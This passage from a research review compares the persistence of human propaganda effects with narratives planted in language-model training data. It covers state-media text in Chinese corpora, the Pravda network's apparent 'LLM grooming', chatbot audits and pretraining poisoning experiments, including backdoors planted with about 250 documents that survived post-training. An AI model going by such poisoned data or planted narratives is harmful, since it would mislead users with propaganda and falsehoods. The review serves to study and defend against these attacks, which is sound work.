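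A side experiment of theirs provides a better measure. Before the main trial, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to half of them and a balanced view to the rest. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained. This is the human equivalent of retention, measured against a comparison group both times. The margins of error are wide, however, and the true figure could be much lower or higher.

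Other effects have lasted at least as long. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, gave people one of five opinion pieces and found shifts of about half a point on a 7-point scale that lasted at least a month. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that conversations with a chatbot reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, with effects that also lasted a month. An article or a conversation gives people reasons they can remember, which a 30-second advertisement rarely does. That may be why these effects outlived the Texas ones, but none of these studies compared the formats directly.

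| Message | Outcome | Time between message and measurement |
|---|---|---|
| *The Birth of a Nation* | Acts: lynchings, Klan chapters, hate crimes. Attitudes in later surveys | One month to a century |
| German radio | Acts: votes, party membership, denunciations | Immediate, or within a few years |
| Rwandan radio | Acts: participation in killing | Weeks or months |
| Texas campaign ads | Attitudes: voting preferences | Days, with a follow-up after a month |
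| Covert chatbot arguments | Attitudes | During and just after eight weeks of use |
| Open chatbot conversation | Attitudes | Minutes |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | Attitudes | Up to a month |

The long-run and short-run studies rarely measure the same thing. Nobody can calculate what share of the film's original effect survived to the 2000s, because lynchings in 1916 and hate groups in 2010 have no common scale. The film studies also follow places, whose residents die and move away, while the experiments follow individual people.

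### The bias towards lasting effects

Researchers who look for traces of an old broadcast and find none will probably have more trouble publishing than those who find some. Those studying effects across a century can also choose among many outcomes and several ways to define each one. Haddad, Kattan and Wochner reanalysed a published link between historical lynchings and Black voter registration generations later. In one version, the estimate changed sign and fell almost to zero, and the result also depended on how they defined lynching and registration rates. This case shows how easily a long-run effect can depend on such choices, though not how common the problem is.

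The choice of subject adds to the bias. Economists study *The Birth of a Nation* because historians already credited it with reviving the Klan. Most films left no organisation behind, and few people look for their effects a century later. Long-run studies can therefore show that lasting influence is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs. Most experiments, by contrast, end within weeks, so they can't show whether an effect lasts for years.

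### When persuasion lasts

Five conditions might explain why some messages last: saturation, exposure at a young age, fit with what people already believe, a lack of rival sources, and institutions that keep repeating the message. Researchers have tested some of these much more thoroughly than others.

The evidence for saturation is mixed. In Texas, even heavy advertising wore off quickly. Velez and colleagues identified in advance the people whose conversations would give the chatbot the most openings. These people received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. However, the difference was only between about two conversations and one, far less exposure than a childhood in Nazi schools. The idea that years of saturation make beliefs last is still an inference from the surveys of people who grew up under indoctrination.

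The idea that persuasion lasts longer in people exposed to it young is also mostly an inference. The German survey found the bump among people who were children under the Nazis, but East Germans who were already adults when communism arrived leaned towards the state even more than younger ones did. An early American study, which Ang cites, found that white schoolchildren were persistently more prejudiced after seeing *The Birth of a Nation*. It tested only children, so it can't show that the effect would have faded sooner in adults.

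Adena and colleagues tested most directly whether a message works better when it fits what people already believe, because they could compare the effects of the same broadcasts in places with different histories. In Ang's study, though, the film seems to have helped the Klan start chapters in all kinds of counties, including those with little history of racial violence. By the 1960s, its effect on Klan activity was concentrated in counties with more past racial violence, more voters for the Democrats (then the party of segregation) and higher church membership. So a message may take hold almost anywhere at first but last only where it suits the people who live there.

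None of these studies isolates the effect of having no rival sources. The reversal on German radio coincided with a change in who controlled the news, but also with a new government and a campaign of intimidation. Election advertising competes with journalists, opponents and friends, which could explain why its effect fades, but it might fade just as quickly without that competition.

Institutions are the best-supported explanation for effects that last beyond a generation. Ang estimated that nearly all of the link between *The Birth of a Nation* and modern hate groups and hate crimes runs through the Klan chapters of the 1920s. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, but the victims of the later crimes also support this explanation, because they include religious and sexual minorities as well as Black people, which fits the Klan's later targets better than the film's. The national organisation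 disbanded in 1944, but many chapters continued independently, and new groups copied their robes and rituals. Decades later, the Klan leader David Duke was still showing the film to new members.

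## What the human evidence suggests about models, and where the comparison fails

Researchers can use experiments on language models to test most of the conditions that seem to make persuasion last in people. Some already use human psychology or the history of propaganda to explain why planted text might work.

### Repeated claims and the illusory truth effect

People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before, even if they have learned nothing more about it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the inflated results of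 small studies, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, and the effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

*Layer of Truth*, which reports an experiment in training models on false versions of well-known facts, calls the effect a "useful analogy" but grants that models lack cognition in the human sense. It uses the term "poisoning by repetition" for false statements that appear often enough to pull a model away from what it learned earlier, even if they don't dominate its training text. *CogBias* (2026) draws the same parallel, citing work in which models were highly confident of incorrect claims they had seen often.

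A model can respond to repetition without having a human bias, because each training update on a sentence makes its words more probable. Models learn true statements the same way. The experiments also differ in design. Participants in an illusory truth study normally see one version of each statement, whereas *Layer of Truth* varied the share of false versions in a set of documents about the same facts, so increasing the number of false versions also reduced the number of true ones.

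*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether repeating a statement within a prompt makes models rate it as truer, as repetition does with people. Four models each played a social media user reading five short news feeds. One statement appeared in every feed, and the model then rated it alongside three new ones. Google's Gemma rated repeated statements as truer. Alibaba's Qwen rated them higher on everything, including how interesting they were, which suggests a general preference for the familiar. Meta's Llama rated them slightly truer but lower in other respects, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth ratings. The experiment didn't involve training, so it can't show what repetition does there, but it is a good reason not to assume that models share the human effect.

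Graf and colleagues make a different comparison, modeling their planted comments on propaganda campaigns, with web crawlers and later language models as the "readers". Both kinds of campaign have to spread text widely, and someone who plants text may ultimately want to reach the people who use the model. Graf and colleagues add that the best sites and wording for reaching a crawler may not be the best for reaching people. Their comparison is about distribution, so it doesn't depend on whether models and people form beliefs in the same way.

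### Does a larger dose last longer?

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked a week later how true they seemed. Each extra repetition added less than the one before, roughly following this curve:

truth rating = a + b × log(1 + number of earlier showings)

Here *a* is the rating of a new statement and *b* is the strength of the effect. On this curve, the first showing raises the rating as much as the next two combined, or as much as showings 14 through 27 combined.

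This result concerns the size of an effect after a week, not how fast it fades. Likewise, in models, if doubling the dose doubles the planted effect both before and after post-training, the fraction retained hasn't changed. If models resemble people who grew up surrounded by propaganda, models given larger doses should keep a larger fraction of the effect after identical post-training. If the fraction stays the same or falls as the dose rises, the comparison fails, even if the model with the largest dose still shows the largest effect.

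Experimenters should also vary the number of planted documents separately from their share of the training text, because a campaign controls how much it publishes but not how much other text the developer collects. Graf and colleagues suggest that saturation may be easier in languages with little text online.

### Does early or late exposure last longer?

If models absorb ideas most deeply early on, as people do in childhood, text planted near the start of pretraining should have a more lasting effect than the same text planted near the end. A fair test would use the same documents and change only their position. It would also compare the two effects after equal amounts of further training, as well as at the end, because early text has more training after it.

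*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models show the age effects seen in human language learning. People find it harder to learn a second language after childhood, and adults who emigrate seldom forget their first, though young children can. The researchers trained models on text in two languages and varied when the second one began. Starting late did not make the second language harder to learn, and the models lost much of the first once it stopped appearing. The human pattern emerged only when the researchers added a penalty that made the model's existing parameters harder to change. Learning a language is very different from absorbing a narrative, but the result shows that early exposure doesn't have an advantage in every system that learns from data.

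### Does a narrative last better when it fits what the model already holds?

Nazi schooling seems to have had a larger effect where antisemitic parties had once done well. Fit with existing beliefs looks less important in laboratory experiments. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, report that repetition increases belief even in claims that contradict what people know, although Ye and colleagues note that it doesn't reliably do so for extremely implausible claims. Most of these experiments use trivia and end within weeks, so fit could still matter for beliefs people care about or for how long a belief lasts.

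To test this on a model, researchers could measure the probability it assigns to each of several narratives, then plant them all at the same dose. If the parallel holds, retention should be higher for the narratives that were more probable at the start. Equal retention, or higher retention for the improbable ones, would count against it. However, a claim that already has a high probability has little room to rise, and retention estimates are unreliable when the original effect is small. The narratives therefore need to differ in initial probability but still produce effects of similar size in the base model.

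### Does the message fade without contrary text?

*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) had 567 people read trivia statements, then rate the truth of some of them on a 7-point scale at each of four later points. Repeated statements scored 0.68 points above new ones immediately afterwards, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. About four-fifths of the effect disappeared within a month, without anyone contradicting the statements. Ye and colleagues found no consistent decline with delay across studies, but those studies differed in many other ways. Henderson and colleagues' result is better evidence on this point because they followed the same people.

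Contradiction can reverse the effect of repetition. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.43 standard deviations when participants got no hint about a statement's truth. When something indicated that a statement was false, repeated statements scored 0.18 standard deviations below new ones. The form of the correction seemed to matter. Simple labels had no reliable effect, whereas telling people later which statements were false had a large one, though this comparison rests on few results.

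The equivalent test for models would start with several copies of one model trained on the planted narrative. One copy would train further on text about unrelated subjects, another on neutral text about the same subject, and a third on text that contradicts the narrative. Each would need a baseline model that had the same further training but was never trained on the narrative. If models resemble people here, unrelated text should weaken the narrative and contrary text should weaken it faster. The comparison would fail if either effect were absent.

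### Does it pass to the next generation?

Families and organisations such as the Klan kept some beliefs alive after the original propaganda had stopped. Language models could do something similar if developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. To test this, researchers would have a model trained on the planted narrative and its clean baseline each write a body of text, then train a new model on each. If the new model trained on the first model's text favours the narrative more than the one trained on the baseline's text, the effect has passed from the old model to the new one.

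How long this could continue depends on how much of the effect survives each handover. If each new model showed half the effect of the one before it, for example, an eighth would remain after three handovers. If nothing were lost, the narrative could last indefinitely without new planting, as it can when an institution keeps repeating it. If the effect vanished at the first handover, that would be evidence against the parallel. The result will depend on how much other text the new model trains on, so a test that uses only model-written text would probably overstate the danger.

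### Where a model is unlike a person

People often have reasons to defend a belief. In one American experiment, participants who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from this and three similar experiments. The models' answers did not closely follow the human pattern, and some models failed to answer so often that the team excluded them. A model has no party loyalty and no neighbours whose approval it could lose, so there is less reason to expect a backlash like the one re-education may have provoked in the American zone of Germany. However, Pate and colleagues cite studies in which models given a persona, such as a political affiliation, showed something like motivated reasoning.

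People can also become suspicious of a message. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which people believed a claim less when it was repeated in a newspaper interview, because the repetition seemed like an attempt to persuade them. Next-word training on an obviously manipulative article still makes the article's words more probable, although the model may also learn what kind of website publishes such articles.

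In *The Trajectory of Truth*, the effect shrank over a month as participants went about their lives. A model's parameters, however, don't change between training runs, so only further training can weaken a planted narrative. Its durability therefore has to be measured in training steps or amounts of text rather than years.

People also meet ideas in sequence over a lifetime, whereas developers usually shuffle pretraining text. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested how much this matters by training models on invented biographies covering 2000 to 2024. Models that saw each person's records in date order did well on the latest period but forgot earlier ones. Models that saw the same records shuffled did well on every period, but the models trained in date order needed 27 to 58% fewer steps to absorb a new fact. A narrative scattered through shuffled text might therefore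 be harder to overwrite than one learned in sequence, though Zhao and Zhu tested only simple facts about people.

Shuffling doesn't remove order entirely, since midtraining and post-training always come after pretraining. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that when a model was fine-tuned in six stages, its activations reflected how recently it had seen each stage's material, and they still did after further training on a mixture of that material. But *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three linguistic orderings and found that the differences in training stability narrowed in larger models.

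Post-training has no close human counterpart. Denazification is the nearest example in the surveys, but it left people with their memories, families and friends. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a planted narrative might disappear from the Assistant's answers while the model could still write fluently as someone who believes it. Experimenters would then need to test the model in other roles as well.

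The same theory is also the best argument for comparing models with people. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, consider the training of models "quite unlike" human learning. But they recommend thinking about the Assistant in human terms, because the characters it draws on come largely from human writing. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" in AI assistants. Human psychology may therefore help predict how an assistant will talk about a narrative it has learned. But the narrative may not fade as it would in a person, because fading depends on the training process, where models and people differ most.

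### The comparison group that historians lack

Models allow much better controlled experiments than people do. An experimenter can train a model that never saw the planted narrative, whereas Voigtländer and Voth could only compare one generation of Germans with others. An experimenter can also copy a model that has learned the narrative and give each copy different further training. Unlike the four occupation zones of Germany, the copies would start with exactly the same planted effect, so any later difference would come from the training or from chance, and repeating the experiment would show how much was chance. The main limit is cost, because most researchers can afford this only with small models, which may not behave like the largest ones.

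The human studies can therefore suggest hypotheses to test on models and show which controls those tests need. But we can't use them to estimate how long a planted narrative lasts in a model, because we have no way to convert a month of ordinary life, or fifty years under a different government, into an amount of further training.

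## Audits of training corpora and deployed chatbots

Researchers audit for influence that has already happened by searching training corpora for text from a particular government, or by putting questions to chatbots that the public uses. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did both in the six studies of *State media control influences large language models*. They examined state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. The first five studies concern China, where both party and commercial newspapers print articles from government scripts.

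### Government text in a Chinese corpus

The team began with CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, whose Chinese part contains about 189 million documents. They compared those documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

To detect copying, they looked for sequences of five words that two documents had in common. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, their measure works out as:

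similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

Two documents counted as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2, which for documents of equal length means sharing at least a fifth of their sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did. However, most matching web pages overlapped with only parts of the government's text rather than reprinting it.

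About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX and 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while for football and the weather it stayed close to the overall rate. A source's share of a whole corpus can therefore greatly understate its share of the text on one subject.

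Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The wording had spread to the rest, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of the matching documents.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models for traces of it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially characteristic of state-coordinated media and 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation came close to the real ending.

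Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as many as they completed from ordinary web text. The team estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the web text, so easier wording doesn't explain the result. The models had very probably seen this language in training, but the test can't show where. It is also weak evidence of the models' opinions, because a model can complete a slogan without agreeing with it.

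The team has since repeated the test on ten newer models. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The team explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to four times as much, which gave the scoring program more text to search for a match.

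### Further training on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same period, and a third on a sample of other Chinese web text. They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave all the copies the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in English so that they could answer questions. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the SFT.

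After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to prompts in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also raised the figure, but by less, so some of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind. The version trained on ordinary web text is therefore a better baseline than the original model. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, and so did the web-text version after 64,000 documents. After the same number of scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

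This experiment bears directly on durability because the effect survived a round of supervised fine-tuning. But Waight and colleagues didn't measure the effect before fine-tuning, so we can't calculate how much of it survived. Their score also counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a small but consistent shift could produce a high score.

The experiment's conditions also favoured survival. The scripted articles were the last text used to train the model before SFT, and the team notes that recent text tends to influence models more than earlier text. The SFT was in English, while the test was in Chinese. Llama 2's original training included very little Chinese, so its answers may have been easier to shift than those of a model trained on much more Chinese. To save computing power, the team trained a small set of added parameters in both stages instead of the whole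 model. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers and that the shift can outlast some post-training, but it doesn't show that this would happen in a commercial model.

### The same question in two languages

In the Llama experiment, scripted news affected answers in Chinese most and had weaker effects in languages that share some Chinese characters, such as Japanese. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China's government should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

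To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which had been written in Chinese, then asked the assistants which answer in each pair was more favourable. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other topics, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

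The team extended the test to more models by using a language model to judge the answers. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The gap could have causes other than state-coordinated media. Chinese writers with no connection to the government may write more warmly about China than English-language writers do. Censorship also removes criticism from the Chinese web without adding any text that a matching program could find. Comparing languages can't separate these causes, so the Llama experiment, which used three kinds of Chinese text, is important to the argument.

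In the sixth study, the team looked beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in the local language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured the people in power, compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly less so. These countries also differ in wealth, history and the amount of text they put online, so the correlation alone can't show that media control is the cause.

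By the time the research appeared, companies had retired the models it tested. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the project's website, covers nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports the same relationship with press freedom. The audit leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, which excludes 2.5% of the test for GPT-5.5 but 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

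The pattern has thus lasted through several generations of models, probably because developers trained each one on newly collected web text that also contained state-coordinated media. Each generation would then have learned the pattern anew, without retaining anything from the old models. The closest human parallel is an institution that teaches the same message to each new generation.

### Russian propaganda in Common Crawl

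Many researchers suspect that the Pravda network's articles are written for machines, unlike China's scripted news, which is written for Chinese readers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model whose developers filter out the network's sites, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 websites. The paper adds that later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles from 2024 alone and concluded that the apparent aim was to flood training data, a tactic they called LLM grooming.

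*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. Their share could be much larger on subjects that few other sites cover.

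DFRLab says these pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers. The number of pages doesn't justify that much confidence, because developers discard most of what Common Crawl collects, and nobody has measured how many such pages it takes to shift an answer about the war. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result, but that result concerned backdoors.

To see whether archived propaganda gets into a model, DFRLab tested the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger Meta model. Its training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its pages, so the researchers used older material. They gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and it reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.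 The model also came close to reproducing a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

DFRLab tried the same method on Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites during 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the site, or the model may have trained on the pages without memorising them, since models memorise a text more readily when it appears many times in their training data. DFRLab's test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it could easily miss a narrative that the model had learned from thousands of differently worded articles.

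In the RT test, DFRLab also gave the model the first sentence of an article to continue, so we don't know how it would have answered a direct question about the laboratories. And because DFRLab tested a base model, the result doesn't show what remains after post-training. DFRLab claims that only full retraining can remove such text once a model has learned it, but its audit didn't test this.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

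NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, has produced the best-known figures on how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) describes an early test in which ten chatbots repeated Russian false narratives in 32% of their answers to 57 prompts. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time.

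Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim.

The choice of questions can make a large difference, because an audit's overall rate is an average over whatever it asks:

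overall rate = (share of ordinary questions × error rate on them) + (share of obscure questions × error rate on them)

Suppose a chatbot repeats falsehoods in 2% of answers to ordinary questions and 30% of answers to obscure ones. An audit with one obscure question in ten would report a rate of 4.8%, and one with only obscure questions would report 30%. We can't tell from either figure how often real users get a false answer, because we don't know how often they ask each kind of question.

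Obscurity can't explain the whole difference, though. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard and wrote another five to match very specific stories on Pravda sites. Wording probably mattered as well. They asked neutral questions, such as whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, and requested a yes or no. NewsGuard asked about each narrative in three ways in the 2024 test, according to an account published by the Business and Human Rights Centre (BHRRC). One prompt was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one explicitly tried to produce disinformation.

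Scoring is another likely reason. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the 2025 report for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They add that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't work out how much the prompts and the scoring each contributed.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources are scarce. Many chatbots search the web before answering, a process called retrieval, and on an obscure topic a propaganda site may be one of the few results. Paywalls make the problem worse. FDD (2026), a memo from the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that state media is free to read while much prominent Western journalism is not, so chatbots often send users to state media.

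The citations fit this explanation. Pravda links appeared in 34 of the 416 answers, all responding to NewsGuard's questions or the very specific ones. None appeared in answers to three broad questions that mainstream media had covered well, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Only four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim.

The false answers are harder to explain this way. Gemini, which never cited a Pravda site, gave 14 of the 21. It may have taken them from other websites or from something it learned in training, or it may have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out invention, but they think it unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes.

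Alyukov and colleagues also treat data voids as a rival explanation to grooming, but the two can work together. A campaign would be most likely to succeed on topics where little else has been published, so a partly successful one would produce much the same pattern of citations as data voids alone. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, argues from NewsGuard's side that propagandists exploit these gaps. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin news in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would be more selective. Bulk translation is evidence about the network's strategy, but it could still fill data voids that the network did not target.

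### A newer audit

In July 2026 NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on a new test, and this time they published a detailed method. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the narrative was true. The team put all 30 to six chatbots with web access and compared the results with those of four search engines.

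In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines did worse by a comparable standard. In 18 of 120 searches (15%), every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

The remaining answers, nearly a fifth of the total, mixed falsehood and correction. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The test's failure rate is about 25% if these mixed answers count as failures and 7% if they do not. Scoring alone can therefore change a result by about 18 percentage points, compared with the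 28-point gap between Alyukov and colleagues' figure and NewsGuard's.

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 | 57, a third of them meant to elicit disinformation | 10 | 32% repeated the false narrative |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Full set not published | 10 | 33% repeated the false narrative |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13, all neutral | 4 | 5% supported the false claim |
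| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30, half neutral and half leading | 6 | 7% did not challenge the narrative, about 25% did not clearly debunk it |

The rates don't form a trend, because the questions, chatbots and scoring all changed. NewsGuard's 2024 scoring counted a refusal as a success. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard believes that chatbots which used to refuse have since begun answering from unreliable sources. A chatbot that stopped refusing could therefore score worse even if it had learned no new falsehoods.

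NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* promotes the company's own data as a safeguard, reporting that leading chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time while a system using NewsGuard's data repeated none. This commercial interest is a good reason to prefer audits with published questions and scoring, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

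### Stored in training or found by searching

A false answer from a chatbot with web access could come from what it learned in training, from a page it has just retrieved, or from both. A retrieved falsehood can disappear as soon as the search results change, but one learned in training stays until someone retrains or edits the model.

The NPR test probably measured mostly retrieval. Its narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, too late for much of the material to have entered the training data of chatbots already in public use that July. Claude's citations also point to retrieval, since it cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded.

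The speed of a correction can also help show whether an error came from the model or its search results. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in the first five months of a trial. Some chatbots corrected themselves within days, often citing Full Fact's new articles, which suggests that the search results had changed and the model had not. Companies can also intervene directly. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that its search summaries had answered incorrectly, those questions no longer produced a summary.

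Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the rest. Their exploratory analysis suggests that fact-checks may improve later answers once they enter the training data. However, fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims that other journalists have probably covered too, and this other coverage may explain part of the gap.

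Auditors can separate what a model learned in training from what it finds through search by testing it with and without search, but this requires close control of the software. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* replaced an earlier audit of Persian-language answers about Iran that had accidentally mixed two things that needed to be measured separately. In one part of the new audit, the chatbot must use its own company's search tool, and the software reports an error instead of silently switching to another search engine. Even then, citations don't reliably show where an answer came from, because a chatbot can cite a source that contradicts its answer.

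### Whether anyone planted it

Most of the text that Waight and colleagues studied probably doesn't count as planted, because its authors weren't writing for models. The Chinese government has coordinated the news to influence people since long before chatbots existed. Waight and colleagues believe its influence on models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, they add that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, though they expect it in future.

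The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models. DFRLab considers it almost certain that this is the network's aim, but it inferred this from the network's behaviour, and nobody has yet shown that the network's pages changed what a model learned in training. The best evidence of such an effect concerns other text, which was probably not meant for models.

Training adjusts a model in the same way whatever the writer of a text intended, so the Llama experiment is relevant to planted narratives even though its articles were written for newspaper readers. But intent could affect how long the supply of such text lasts. A government that controls its press for domestic reasons will keep producing the same messages whether or not models learn from them, whereas a campaign aimed at models might stop if its sponsors decided it wasn't working.

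## Experiments that plant text during pretraining

Researchers who pretrain their own models can compare them with a model trained without the planted text, a baseline that audits of finished chatbots lack. These few experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether text planted in pretraining outlasts post-training.

### Preferences and false comparisons

Zhang and colleagues ran the first such experiment, planting text that made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. To plant opinions, they chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. They picked the favoured product at random and always favoured the wrong answer to the factual comparisons. They used GPT-4o to write 50 questions about each pair, planted 40 of them with answers as short conversations, and kept the other ten for testing. The conversations imitated the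 formats of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the format used later in post-training.

After SFT and DPO, the models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. When the team asked the largest model whether Texas is bigger than California, it answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

The team had to repeat these claims many times to reach a dose of 0.1%. That share of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, and the team had at most 4,000 short exchanges to fill it, so each exchange must have appeared hundreds of times. The models were also undertrained. They saw about 5% of the text that the original versions learned from, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for its fully trained counterpart. Nobody knows whether training on the other 95% would have diluted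 the planted opinions.

Post-training removed the backdoor's intended effect, which was to switch off safety behaviour, but it did not restore normal behaviour. The trigger often made the poisoned models write incoherently.

### Why 250 documents may not plant a narrative

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of a corpus, the amount of text needed grows with the corpus. At 0.1%, a corpus of a trillion tokens would need a billion poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether an attacker needs a fixed share or only a fixed number of documents. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught it to write gibberish after a trigger.

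The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

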